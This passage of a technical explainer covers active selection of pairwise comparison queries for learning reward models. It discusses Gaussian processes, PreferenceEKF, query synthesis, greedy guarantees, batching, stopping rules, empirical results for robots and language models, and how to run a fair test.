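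The updates in the table are exact because there are only four possible combinations of weights. Other reward models need approximations, which differ in how much computation they take and in the errors they can introduce.

### Samples, normal approximations and ensembles

The update that takes the least computation reweights the posterior samples used to score the query, this time for the answer the labeler gave. But a few samples soon hold most of the weight. The usual measure of this is the effective number of samples, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. An answer to Q reduces 1,000 equally weighted samples to an effective 550, and an answer to P then leaves about 350. After 11 answers as informative as Q's, each about a different weight being estimated, a single sample would hold most of the weight. The program therefore has to draw new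 samples every few answers, using all the answers so far.

A normal approximation stores only a mean and a covariance matrix. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights given all the answers and fits a normal distribution to the curvature at that point. A Kalman filter updates the current mean and covariance using only the newest answer, so the work per answer doesn't grow as answers accumulate. Both methods produce a distribution with a single peak, which can't represent a weight that is either −1 or +1. In the running example, one Kalman-style step on Q therefore leaves weight 2 with a variance of 0.31 instead of 0.18.

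The usual method for neural networks is to retrain an ensemble on all the answers so far, because training on the newest answer alone would erase what the networks learned from earlier ones. Training five networks takes five times as long as training one. An ensemble can also miss possibilities. If all five networks give height no weight, for example, their predictions never differ because of it, and no query about height gets a high score.

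### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It assumes that segments with similar features have similar rewards, but it doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of those features. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) fitted one to comparisons of robot clips. They fixed the reward of one arbitrary point at zero, since comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

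With two-way answers, the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so the program has to approximate it. The researchers chose the Laplace approximation over expectation propagation, which fits a bell curve to each answer's contribution in turn and is more accurate but slower. After N comparisons, the program has to invert a 2N-by-2N matrix. The time this takes grows with the cube of N, so twice as many answers take about eight times as long. The method also needs a short list of features. When the true reward was a weighted sum of ten features, the Gaussian process learned more slowly than a linear model.

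Scoring every pair from 1,000 clips by information gain took about 83 seconds per query, longer than a person would want to wait. A faster variant used the current favorite as one clip in every pair, which left 999 pairs to score and took 0.12 seconds. In a driving simulation, this variant found good behaviour sooner, but the full search found better behaviour after enough answers. The variant was also poor at learning the reward of clips far from the best one.

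In a user study, ten people taught a robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. Each method got 15 comparisons per person. The Gaussian process with chosen queries predicted 74% of each person's other answers, compared with 62% for both a Gaussian process with random queries and a linear model with chosen ones. There were only five test answers per person, but people also rated the robot's final shots. The average ratings, in the same order, were 6.9, 5.1 and 3.4 out of 9. The linear model was at a disadvantage because a weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so it can't represent a preference for a target in the middle.

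### PreferenceEKF

PreferenceEKF, Zhou and Biyik's method, applies a Kalman filter to a neural network. Their main tests used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, as in a common running task, such a network has about 5,400 parameters, so a full covariance matrix would have about 29 million entries. The filter instead works in a 200-dimensional subspace, where the matrix has 40,000 entries.

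The program sets up the subspace before the active queries begin.

1. It trains the network on eight labeled comparisons for 420 small steps.
2. It drops the first 20 steps and saves the parameters at every other one after that, which gives 200 snapshots.
3. It finds the directions in which the snapshots vary most, by singular value decomposition, and stores them as the columns of a matrix A.

From then on, the network's parameters are θ* + Az, where θ* is the final snapshot and the filter adjusts only the 200 numbers in z. If there are no labeled comparisons to start with, random directions also work. In the tests, they did at least as well as the snapshot directions once the subspace was large enough.

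Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of z. Let p be the predicted probability of answer A at the mean, h the gradient of p with respect to z, and V the assumed noise in an answer. Write y = 1 if the labeler picks A and y = 0 if the labeler picks B. In simplified form, the update is

$$K = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top \Sigma h + V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K\,(y-p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K h^\top \Sigma$$

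After each answer, the filter shifts the mean in proportion to how surprising the answer was and shrinks the covariance along the direction the query tested. It also adds a little variance before each update to prevent overconfidence.

The formula treats an answer as a noisy measurement of a probability, with V fixed at 0.07, but under Bradley-Terry the variance of an answer is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.01 when p is 99%. The gradient h also contains the factor p(1 − p), so when the network is confident, h is close to zero and a single step barely moves the mean, even if the answer contradicts the prediction. Zhou and Biyik repeat the step five times per answer, recomputing the gradient each time, which lets a surprising answer move the mean further. They found the results sensitive to all three noise settings. If the starting variance was too large and V too small, the network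 overfitted after a few queries, and with the opposite settings it hardly learned.

The main tests used 12 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour. The tasks covered simulated running robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each learner used information gain to choose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000 pairs. A simulated labeler always answered and was wrong 5% to 15% of the time. Zhou and Biyik scored each learner by the area under its learning curve, which is larger when predictions become accurate early. They compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods: an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation, and a method that randomly samples only the last layer's weights. For each method, the table shows the difference in area between chosen and random queries, and PreferenceEKF's lead over that method when both chose their queries.

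| Method | Benefit of choosing queries | p-value of that benefit | PreferenceEKF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

In these tests, PreferenceEKF learned from fewer labels than most of its rivals. Its update method helped more than its choice of queries, which contributed little. With random queries, it would still have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen queries. Its lead over last-layer sampling was too small to rule out chance. When queries were scored by disagreement instead of information gain, PreferenceEKF did no better with chosen queries than with random ones.

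PreferenceEKF had a much clearer advantage in speed. Its runs took 12.1 minutes, compared with roughly an hour for the ensemble, 355 minutes for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling. With random queries it took 9.9 minutes, so choosing the queries added only about two minutes. The other methods are slower mostly because they retrain on every earlier answer. When Zhou and Biyik limited them to the same computation per update, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn.

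PreferenceEKF also made well-calibrated predictions. On one walking task, it had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and the second-lowest Brier score, behind the ensemble, though the comparison used only three random seeds. In a separate test with five sampled models per method, it assigned a typical probability of 80% to the labeler's actual answers, compared with 60% for the ensemble and 46% for dropout.

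Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward, even though some methods predicted better than others. When the labels came from crowdworkers instead of a simulation, no method predicted them well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowdworkers had different preferences, which a posterior with a single peak can't represent. They are also unsure whether the method would work for reward models as large as those used with language models.

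### Where candidate pairs come from

The simplest source of candidates is a fixed pool. It's convenient because every clip exists before labeling starts, but the learner can't ask about behaviour that isn't in the pool. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues made their clips by having simulated robots act at random, and most of the clips were dull. One robot was supposed to knock a falling capsule into a basket and usually missed it altogether.

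A program can instead construct the best pair directly. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) treat a person's taste as a point w in a space of items. They assume that the person prefers whichever of two items is closer to w, and that the noise in each judgment grows with the squared distance from w. Under these assumptions, a person answers unreliably when the two items are almost identical or when both are far from what the person wants.

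Their method, Info-Synth, approximates the posterior by a normal distribution with mean μ and builds the pair

$$\mu + r v_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mu - r v_1$$

where v₁ is the direction in which the posterior is most spread out. Centering the pair on μ makes the two answers equally likely. Placing the items along v₁ makes the answer as clear as possible for the person, whichever side of μ their taste lies on. A one-dimensional search finds the half-distance r. In one dimension, the clearest question for a given person has one item exactly at their ideal point, so r should be about as large as the learner's typical error.

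The A-optimal formula also gives the direction v₁. Among feature differences of a fixed length with even predicted odds, one along v₁ gives the largest expected reduction in total variance.

Info-Synth constructs a query with about S × d² multiplications, where S is the number of posterior samples and d is the number of dimensions. Scoring a pool of P pairs takes about P × S × d. With 1,000 samples, ten dimensions and all 499,500 pairs of a thousand clips, Info-Synth needs about 100,000 multiplications, compared with about five billion for scoring the pool.

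The constructed pair may not exist in the dataset, however, and replacing each item with its nearest neighbor can change the distance and direction between them that made the query informative. Nadagouda and colleagues instead rank the available pairs by how far their midpoint lies from μ and how far their difference lies from 2rv₁, then compute the exact information gain only for the top-ranked pairs. They tested this on one user's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using 128 dimensions. Computing the gain for 20% or 60% of the pairs gave accuracy comparable to computing it for all of them, and took much less time.

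*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for constructing queries. When answers are noisy, learning from pairs the learner is given is hard in general, but a learner that can construct its own pairs has strong guarantees. The paper also mentions the usual objection that people may be unable to make sense of artificial queries. For example, a point between two summaries in an abstract space isn't a readable summary. The objection is weaker when the items are machine settings. Nadagouda and colleagues also tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, where any setting can be run and watched, and Info-Synth had the lowest tracking errors.

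Candidates can also come from the policy in training. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) generates each new pair with the latest learned version of a controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The argument for this is that a policy improves by adjusting what it currently does, so correcting the reward for behaviour it never produces helps little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls queries about such behaviour wasteful.

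Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, combine this idea with two filters.

1. For each recorded run, the program adds up the log probabilities that the current policy gives to the actions in it. It discards runs that score below average and samples the rest in proportion to how many standard deviations they lie above it. Old runs can therefore return if the policy would still behave that way.
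2. It cuts the runs into segments, pairs them at random, and drops every pair on which all three reward networks predict the same winner. It ranks the others by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability.
3. It describes each remaining query by its sequence of predicted reward differences, groups similar queries by k-means clustering, and asks the one closest to the center of each group.

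The rule for dropping pairs is crude because it considers only which segment is predicted to win. If the predictions for segment A are 55%, 75% and 95%, they all favor A, so the program discards the pair, even though the learner could still learn a lot from the answer about the size of the gap.

DUO matched or beat five other methods on six of seven simulated control tasks. On a door-opening task, every method reached a similar level, but DUO needed about 2,760 queries while the others used nearly their whole budget. Removing any of DUO's three components made the results worse. In a small test, one person who knew the task answered 150 queries to teach a four-legged robot to wave a hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the baseline's robot could hardly stand.

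Feng and colleagues don't model refusals, and sampling from the current policy could make them more common, because as a policy converges, its runs become more alike and more of the pairs are near-ties. DAPPER avoided this by training a new policy from scratch for each round of comparisons.

### What greedy selection guarantees

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, showed when greedily choosing one query at a time comes close to planning the whole sequence. The main condition is that a query's expected benefit never grows as responses come in, whatever they are. The expected benefit must also never be negative. Greedy selection then achieves, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benefit of the best possible strategy with the same number of queries. A weaker guarantee holds if each choice is only approximately the best, for instance because the learner didn't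 score every pair. If queries take different amounts of time or money, the guarantee applies to a learner that maximizes expected benefit per unit of time or money.

Volume removal meets the condition, but expected variance reduction does not. One cause is contradictory answers, which can restore a query's original value, as with P in the running example, but the condition can also fail without them. Suppose that the weights are normally distributed with variances of 4 and 1, and that the learner can measure any combination of them exactly. Measuring only weight 2 reduces the total variance by 1. If the learner measures the sum of the two weights first, measuring weight 2 then reveals weight 1 as well and reduces the total variance by 1.6.

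Chamon and Ribeiro (2017), in *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design*, proved that variance reduction has a weaker version of the property. They assumed measurements that depend linearly on the unknowns, with added noise, so that the variance falls by the same amount whatever the result. Suppose the unknowns are uncorrelated, with variance σ² each, and no measurement has a signal-to-noise ratio above γ. A greedy choice of k measurements then achieves at least 1 − e^(−α) of the best possible reduction, where

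$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{1 + 2k\sigma^2\gamma}$$

As the measurements get noisier, γ shrinks, α approaches 1, and the guarantee approaches 63% of the best reduction. Comparisons are noisy, which raises the guarantee, but it still weakens quickly as k grows. If the normal approximation holds, the signal-to-noise ratio of a comparison is p(1 − p)|x|². With even odds, σ² = 1 and a feature difference of length 1, this ratio is 0.25. For 20 queries, α is then at least 1/11, and the guarantee is 9%.

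Chamon and Ribeiro note that greedy designs do much better than the bound in practice. In their simulations, greedy selection compared well with a standard optimization method that takes more computation. When the measurements were precise, even random designs did well, so the weak guarantee mattered least in that case. D-optimal selection has the full 63% guarantee for linear measurements, but it applies to the volume of the plausible region. That volume can shrink a lot because the estimate becomes very precise in one direction while staying vague in the others.

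For comparisons, greedy variance reduction has no proven guarantee that is useful in practice. Its main justification is that it takes little computation and planning further ahead is hard.

### Batches and slow labelers

Updating after every answer requires a labeler who is willing to wait. The method in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) generates several queries at once because people otherwise had to wait for an optimization before each new question. Batches are also necessary if many people label at the same time, or if a contractor returns answers the next day.

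Choosing the queries with the highest scores often produces a poor batch. Suppose the pool contains several pairs with the same feature difference as Q. Each scores 0.74 at the start and P scores 0.70, so the two highest-scoring queries are both copies of Q. Allowing for refusals, these two would reduce the variance by 0.88 in total, because the second mostly repeats the first. One copy of Q together with P would reduce it by 1.43.

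Clustering, as in DUO, prevents redundant queries within a batch. But it requires a measure of similarity, and queries that look similar aren't always redundant. Kaufmann and colleagues write that researchers rarely search for the best diverse batch because the computation is intractable.

Another method is to update the posterior after selecting Q as if a response had arrived, then score the remaining pairs, select the next one, and repeat until the batch is full. Averaging over every combination of responses is too slow, since ten queries with three possible responses each have 59,049 combinations. But under the normal approximation, the covariance shrinks by the same amount whether the answer is A or B, so a single imagined update covers both. In the running example, an imagined answer to Q lowers the formula's score for a second copy of Q from 0.62 to 0.11, after the discount for refusals.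 P scores 0.60 by the same formula, so the program selects it second.

Imagined answers also help when labelers are slow. The learner treats each pending query as answered so that it doesn't send a near-copy to another labeler. When the real answer arrives, it replaces the imagined one. If the labeler declines, the learner removes the imagined update, and similar pairs regain their scores. The order in which answers arrive doesn't affect the posterior under exact Bayesian updates, but it has a slight effect with a Kalman filter because each step depends on the current mean.

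A batch that is too large wastes labels because the learner chooses all of it before seeing any of the answers. Part of DUO's advantage may come from smaller batches, since its clustering step often selects fewer queries per session, which spreads the same budget over more of the training. When Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' queries out in the same way on a walking task, those methods improved, but DUO stayed ahead.

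### When to stop asking

The learner can decide when to stop by subtracting each question's cost from its score, a rule Bıyık and colleagues applied to information gain in their 2019 work on easy questions. The cost can depend on the query, for example on how long the clips are or how many similar questions the person has already seen.

In the running example, if every question carries a penalty of 0.4 units of variance, both Q and P are worth asking at the start. Once the labeler has answered Q, another query like it would be worth −0.33, so only P is still worth asking. If the labeler answers P as well, the best remaining score is 0.22, which is less than the penalty, and the learner stops. The two answers have reduced the total variance from 5 to 1.86. If the labeler keeps declining P instead, P's score falls below 0.4 after eight refusals in a row, so the learner stops long before the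 86th.

Looking one query ahead is enough if queries only lose value as answers accumulate, because a query that isn't worth asking now won't be worth asking later. Otherwise the learner can stop too early. Suppose only weight 1 affects the decision, and it has a variance of 1, while weight 2 has a variance of 100. Even an exact measurement of their sum would remove only about 0.01 of the variance of weight 1, and measuring weight 2 alone would remove none. If each query must remove more than 0.1 to be worth asking, the learner asks neither, although the two together would reveal weight 1 completely. Looking two queries ahead would catch this case, but the learner would have to score pairs of queries instead of single ones.

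In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), pairs of replies arrive one at a time, and the learner requests a label only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a set threshold. With the threshold at zero, it requests a label for every pair, so the number of labels grows linearly with the number of rounds. Deciding on each pair as it arrives, without a stopping rule, suits a chatbot in use, where the learner can't go back to an earlier pair but may meet an unfamiliar one at any time.

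An overconfident learner stops too early under any such stopping rule. To guard against this, the learner can ask a few dozen randomly chosen queries before stopping and compare the answers with its predicted probabilities. If the labeler contradicts many of the confident predictions, the posterior is too narrow, and the learner should widen it and continue.

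## Does choosing comparisons this way save labels?

A selection rule saves labels if it leads to an equally good policy with fewer queries than random selection. Random selection is the baseline that matters because it needs no posterior and no extra computation. Beating another selection rule is weaker evidence, since that rule may itself be worse than random.

A comparison of selection rules has to count the queries that people decline. Suppose a rule reaches some target with 100 answers and random selection needs 150, so the rule needs a third fewer answers. If people answer 30% of the rule's queries and 60% of the random ones, the rule has to show them 333 queries, a third more than the 250 that random selection needs.

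The slides for Stanford's course put the possible saving at 80% of the annotation cost but cite no study for the figure. To save that much, a chosen query has to give the learner as much information as five random ones do on average. This can happen if four-fifths of the pool is uninformative, for example because one clip in each of those pairs is plainly better. If half the pool is uninformative and the other half is equally informative throughout, no rule can save more than 50%.

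### Robots and simulated control

In their 2019 work on easy questions, Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and an arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task they drew 100 random sets of reward weights and simulated a user with each set. The learner picked its questions from 500,000 candidate pairs. They measured progress by the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and weights sampled from the posterior, which is 1 when every sample points the same way as the true weights. On every task, the learner made faster progress with information gain than with volume removal.

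The published comparison with random questions measures only users' mistakes. Simulated users made far fewer mistakes on information-gain questions than on volume-removal questions, but only slightly fewer than on random ones. Much of the difference in difficulty between the two methods therefore arose because the volume-removal questions were unusually hard.

The user studies didn't test random questions either, and people had to pick one of the two options. Fifteen people taught the car and the tossing robot in simulation, and 12 taught a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in shuffled order and without knowing which rule had produced which question. People rated the information-gain questions easier in all three settings, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from them. The studies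 are good evidence against volume removal, but they don't show how many questions information gain saves over random choice or what happens when people may decline.

Two years earlier, Christiano and colleagues had compared choosing queries by disagreement with choosing them at random, keeping the rest of their system the same. They used 700 simulated labels and five runs for each robotics task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game. The effect varied by task, and on some tasks the learner did better with random queries.

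Other design choices had clearer effects in the same experiments. When the program gathered all its labels at the start of training instead of throughout, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly. Comparing single frames instead of clips would have taken many more comparisons for the same result. The simulated labeler made no errors. On the robotics tasks, real people's labels ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful, except on one task where people's labels worked better.

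Results from *B-Pref* are more favourable to active selection. Lee and colleagues ran each selection scheme ten times in the test with the walking four-legged robot. The rules based on uncertainty beat uniform sampling, even though their queries produced more ties. A rule that spread its queries evenly over the available pairs did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to run. These results come from one task, though, and the 2017 results varied a lot between tasks.

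How much selection helps also depends on how many labels the learner already has. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* used recordings of a simulated cheetah moving at random. With 50 random queries to start and ten more per round, choosing queries by disagreement scored 41.6 and choosing them at random scored 34.2. The lead was smaller with 25 starting queries, probably because they were too few to train a useful ensemble. It was also smaller with 100, which were enough to learn a good reward without selection.

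*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several labelers whose preferences conflict, normally draws its queries uniformly. In simulated control, switching to the most uncertain pairs in a pool ten times as large brought a modest gain, and uniform sampling already achieved most of the possible return. How much behaviour each query showed mattered much more than which segments it showed, which agrees with the 2017 finding about frames and clips.

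None of these studies tests the full method, expected variance reduction multiplied by a learned answer probability, on behaviour segments. CLARIFY comes close, but it ranks pairs by disagreement after favouring those that people can tell apart. DAPPER learns an answer probability but doesn't estimate how much an answer would reduce the variance. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals against the budget, but they were classifying text. The support for using the full method on behaviour segments is therefore limited to the derivation and tests of its parts.

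### Reward models for text

Saving labels would be most valuable for text. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) estimate that one person working full-time, at five minutes per comparison, would have needed more than four years to label the close to 100,000 comparisons used in an earlier summarization project. They tried to reduce this work with an ensemble, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017. By Gleave and Irving's count, the 2017 rule had helped on about three-quarters of its tasks.

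Their reward models started from a language model with 417 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each member of the ensemble was a copy of this model with a new final layer and its own resample of the data. The program repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries from a pool of 92,858 and requested the human label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared four ways of choosing that one pair:

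- at random;
- the pair whose predicted odds were closest to even;
- the pair that a randomly picked member of the ensemble rated highest;
- the pair on which the members disagreed most.

Over five runs, none of the three active rules was significantly more accurate than random selection.

Gleave and Irving ran a further experiment to find the cause. They trained a stand-in labeler on the full dataset, so they knew exactly how noisy each of its answers was. They then checked whether the ensemble disagreed most on the pairs it predicted worst. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best.

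With a correlation that low, choosing pairs by disagreement would miss much of the possible gain. Suppose that error measures how useful a pair is, and that both error and disagreement follow bell curves. The best of 16 random pairs would then be 1.8 standard deviations more useful than average. The pair with the most disagreement would be only about 0.7 standard deviations more useful, and label noise would hide part of that gain.

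The ensemble's predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. This kind of calibration isn't enough for choosing queries, because it doesn't separate the learner's uncertainty from the labeler's.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* had more success with its weighted-sum reward model, which used features from a language model with two billion parameters. The learner requested labels in batches of 50, and the researchers repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of Anthropic's data. Besides testing how well each reward model predicted people's choices, they used it to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, then scored the picks with two larger reward models. The paper's greedy rule did better than random selection and four other rules at all three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

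The contrast with Gleave and Irving's result fits the theory. With a weighted sum, the learner can calculate its uncertainty fairly well, whereas an ensemble of large networks gives only a rough estimate. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the data and the selection rule, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. The researchers who tested the greedy rule also didn't train a language model on any of the rewards, so their results don't show how much the final model would have improved.

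### Choosing pairs to train the language model directly

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether choosing the comparisons helps.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained four models with up to seven billion parameters. The models wrote new replies during training, and reward models or versions of GPT-5 labeled them. The active rule first picked the prompts on which the model's replies were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Each run used about 10,000 pairs. The study measured the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's. The table shows the active rule's lead over random selection on prompts about harmlessness, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

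| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, a weak reward model | +22.8 | −1.2 | +18.5 |
| Beaver, a safety reward model | +1.2 | +0.3 | +21.0 |
| Skywork, a strong reward model | −4.4 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −7.0 | −18.7 | −3.4 |

The active rule leads random selection in six cases and trails it in the other six. Its three large leads all come from settings where the random runs had standard deviations of 20 to 39 points. In those settings, some of the random runs collapsed, and the models lost much of their general ability. The active rule mostly prevented this, which is a benefit, but a different one from needing fewer labels. With the two better judges, random selection was usually ahead.

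Some of the win rates also mean very little. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the win rate was above 70% even though all 16 sampled replies were empty by step 500.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found large label savings with a different pool. For each of about 60,000 prompts, the researchers collected replies from 30 language models of very different sizes. An ensemble predicted the quality of each reply, a selection rule picked two of them, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers then used the chosen pairs to train an eight-billion-parameter model and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, in percentage points.

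| Rule for picking the two replies | Language model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large Qwen model against small one, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The two rules that favor large gaps produced better language models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

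This is less encouraging for expected variance reduction than it looks, because the most similar rule in the table, which picks the most uncertain outcome, did worse than random selection for the language model. For the reward model, its lead was 1.9 points, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. A pair with a large predicted gap usually has a predictable winner, so the learner gains little information about the reward from the label. The pair is still useful for training because it contrasts a clearly good reply with a clearly bad one.

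The method in the bottom row gives a further reason to doubt the value of the labels. It always pairs a reply from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion, and counts the larger model's reply as the better one. It had the highest average for language models without using any labels. But most of its lead over the other gap-seeking rules came from one benchmark, it produced by far the worst reward model, and it did much worse with two other training algorithms.

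Both studies favoured pairs with large predicted gaps, so the rule alone doesn't explain why their results differ. The difference probably comes from the pools. When one model writes all the replies, as in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, the replies tend to be similar and few pairs have large gaps. Thirty models of different sizes provide many such pairs, which a random draw often misses.

### Why the gains disappear

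The most basic reason this method can fail to save labels is a poor posterior. If the learner's estimate of its own uncertainty is mostly noise, it chooses queries almost at random, and the extra computing brings little benefit. The queries can be worse than random ones if the errors consistently favor certain pairs, such as those that nobody can judge.

A wrong model of how people choose can also make the learner slow to correct a mistake. In the running example, the learner's model assumes that an answer to query Q has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the labeler is tired and presses a button at random on one query in five, the chance is actually 14%. After one answer, the learner's uncertainty about weight 2 falls so far that Q's score drops from 0.82 to 0.08, and the learner moves on to other queries. If that answer was wrong, the learner may not ask about weight 2 again for a long time.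 Random selection keeps producing queries about weight 2, so it has more chances to correct the error.

In other cases, all the available pairs are about equally informative, so no rule can beat a random draw, however good its posterior is. Gleave and Irving point out that their learner had to choose from existing pairs of summaries and might have gained more if it could construct new ones. Oh and colleagues suspect that fresh replies from the model in training are already informative enough for random selection to work well. This is consistent with the advice on Stanford's slides that selection should help most with varied prompts, a large pool and a budget below 10,000 labels.

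Labels can also lose value when the model changes. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two versions of Gemma on different data, then trained both on the same three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best result for one version and the worst for the other. Labels that suit today's model may therefore suit its replacement badly, while a random sample isn't tailored to any model. But Melikidze and colleagues chose pairs with one reward model and got good results when they trained separate models on them, so the loss isn't inevitable. *ActiveDPO* also reports that selection methods tend to perform more alike on very noisy data and with larger models.

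Finally, the computing can cost more than the labels. One round of selection and training took Oh and colleagues 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection. Let c be the extra computing cost per query and ℓ the cost of a label. If a rule reduces the number of queries by a share s, it saves money only if

$$(1-s)(\ell + c) < \ell, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s > \frac{c}{\ell + c}$$

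Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and each round yields one label. The extra 172 seconds then cost 14 cents. If a labeler earns $15 an hour and takes five minutes to compare two summaries, a label costs $1.25, and the rule saves money if it cuts the number of queries by more than about 10%. If the labeler compares two robot clips in four seconds, a label costs less than 2 cents, and the cut would have to exceed about 90%. These prices are invented, and collecting many labels per round would lower the extra cost per label. But paying for this selection makes more sense for long texts and expert labelers than for short clips. The formulas for a weighted-sum reward avoid the problem because they cost almost nothing to compute.

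### A fair test

A test of the full method needs four groups, all drawing from the same pool of segments:

1. random selection;
2. expected variance reduction alone;
3. the answer probability alone;
4. the two multiplied together.

If the test included only the first and last groups, a good result could come entirely from avoiding pairs that people decline. Using the same pool for every group also separates the effect of choosing queries from the effect of producing more varied behaviour, which explains part of DAPPER's success. The pools soon differ between groups if the agent keeps learning during the test, so it makes sense to test the method on a fixed collection first and during training afterwards.

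The labelers should be people who may decline, and they should have a separate button for each kind of refusal. Declined queries should count toward the query budget, and so should any queries the program uses to fit its answer-probability model. All four groups should learn from refusals in the same way. Otherwise, the test can't separate the effect of how queries are chosen from the effect of how responses are treated.

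The labeling budget should be measured in labeler minutes, including time spent on refusals and waiting for the next pair. A person who takes four seconds per response gets through 900 queries in an hour. If the chosen pairs are harder and take five seconds, the same hour covers only 720, so the method has to do as well as random selection with 20% fewer queries just to use the same amount of time. If the person also waits three seconds for the program to pick each pair, the total falls to 450.

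Each method's settings also need to be chosen in advance, preferably on a different task. Melikidze and colleagues tuned their selection methods as well as their training methods, which is reasonable in a study with cheap automatic labels. A team that pays people for labels would have to spend part of its budget on tuning.

The test should measure the quality of the final policy, because a reward model can predict more choices correctly without producing better behaviour, as Zhou and Biyik's tests showed. For a robot, new labelers could compare the final policies without knowing which group each came from. For a language model, the test also needs benchmarks of general ability, to catch failures like the empty replies that won 70% of their comparisons.

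Such a test needs enough runs to detect a realistic difference. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, roughly as they did with the Skywork judge, three runs per group can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about six runs per group, or about 250 if some runs collapse and the standard deviation rises to 20 points. Each run should include measurements of the policy's quality at several points, such as after 15, 30 and 60 minutes of labeling. The saving is the difference in how much labeling time the groups need to reach the same quality. If random selection needs 60 minutes to reach a level that the full method reaches in 45, the method has saved a quarter of the labeler's time.
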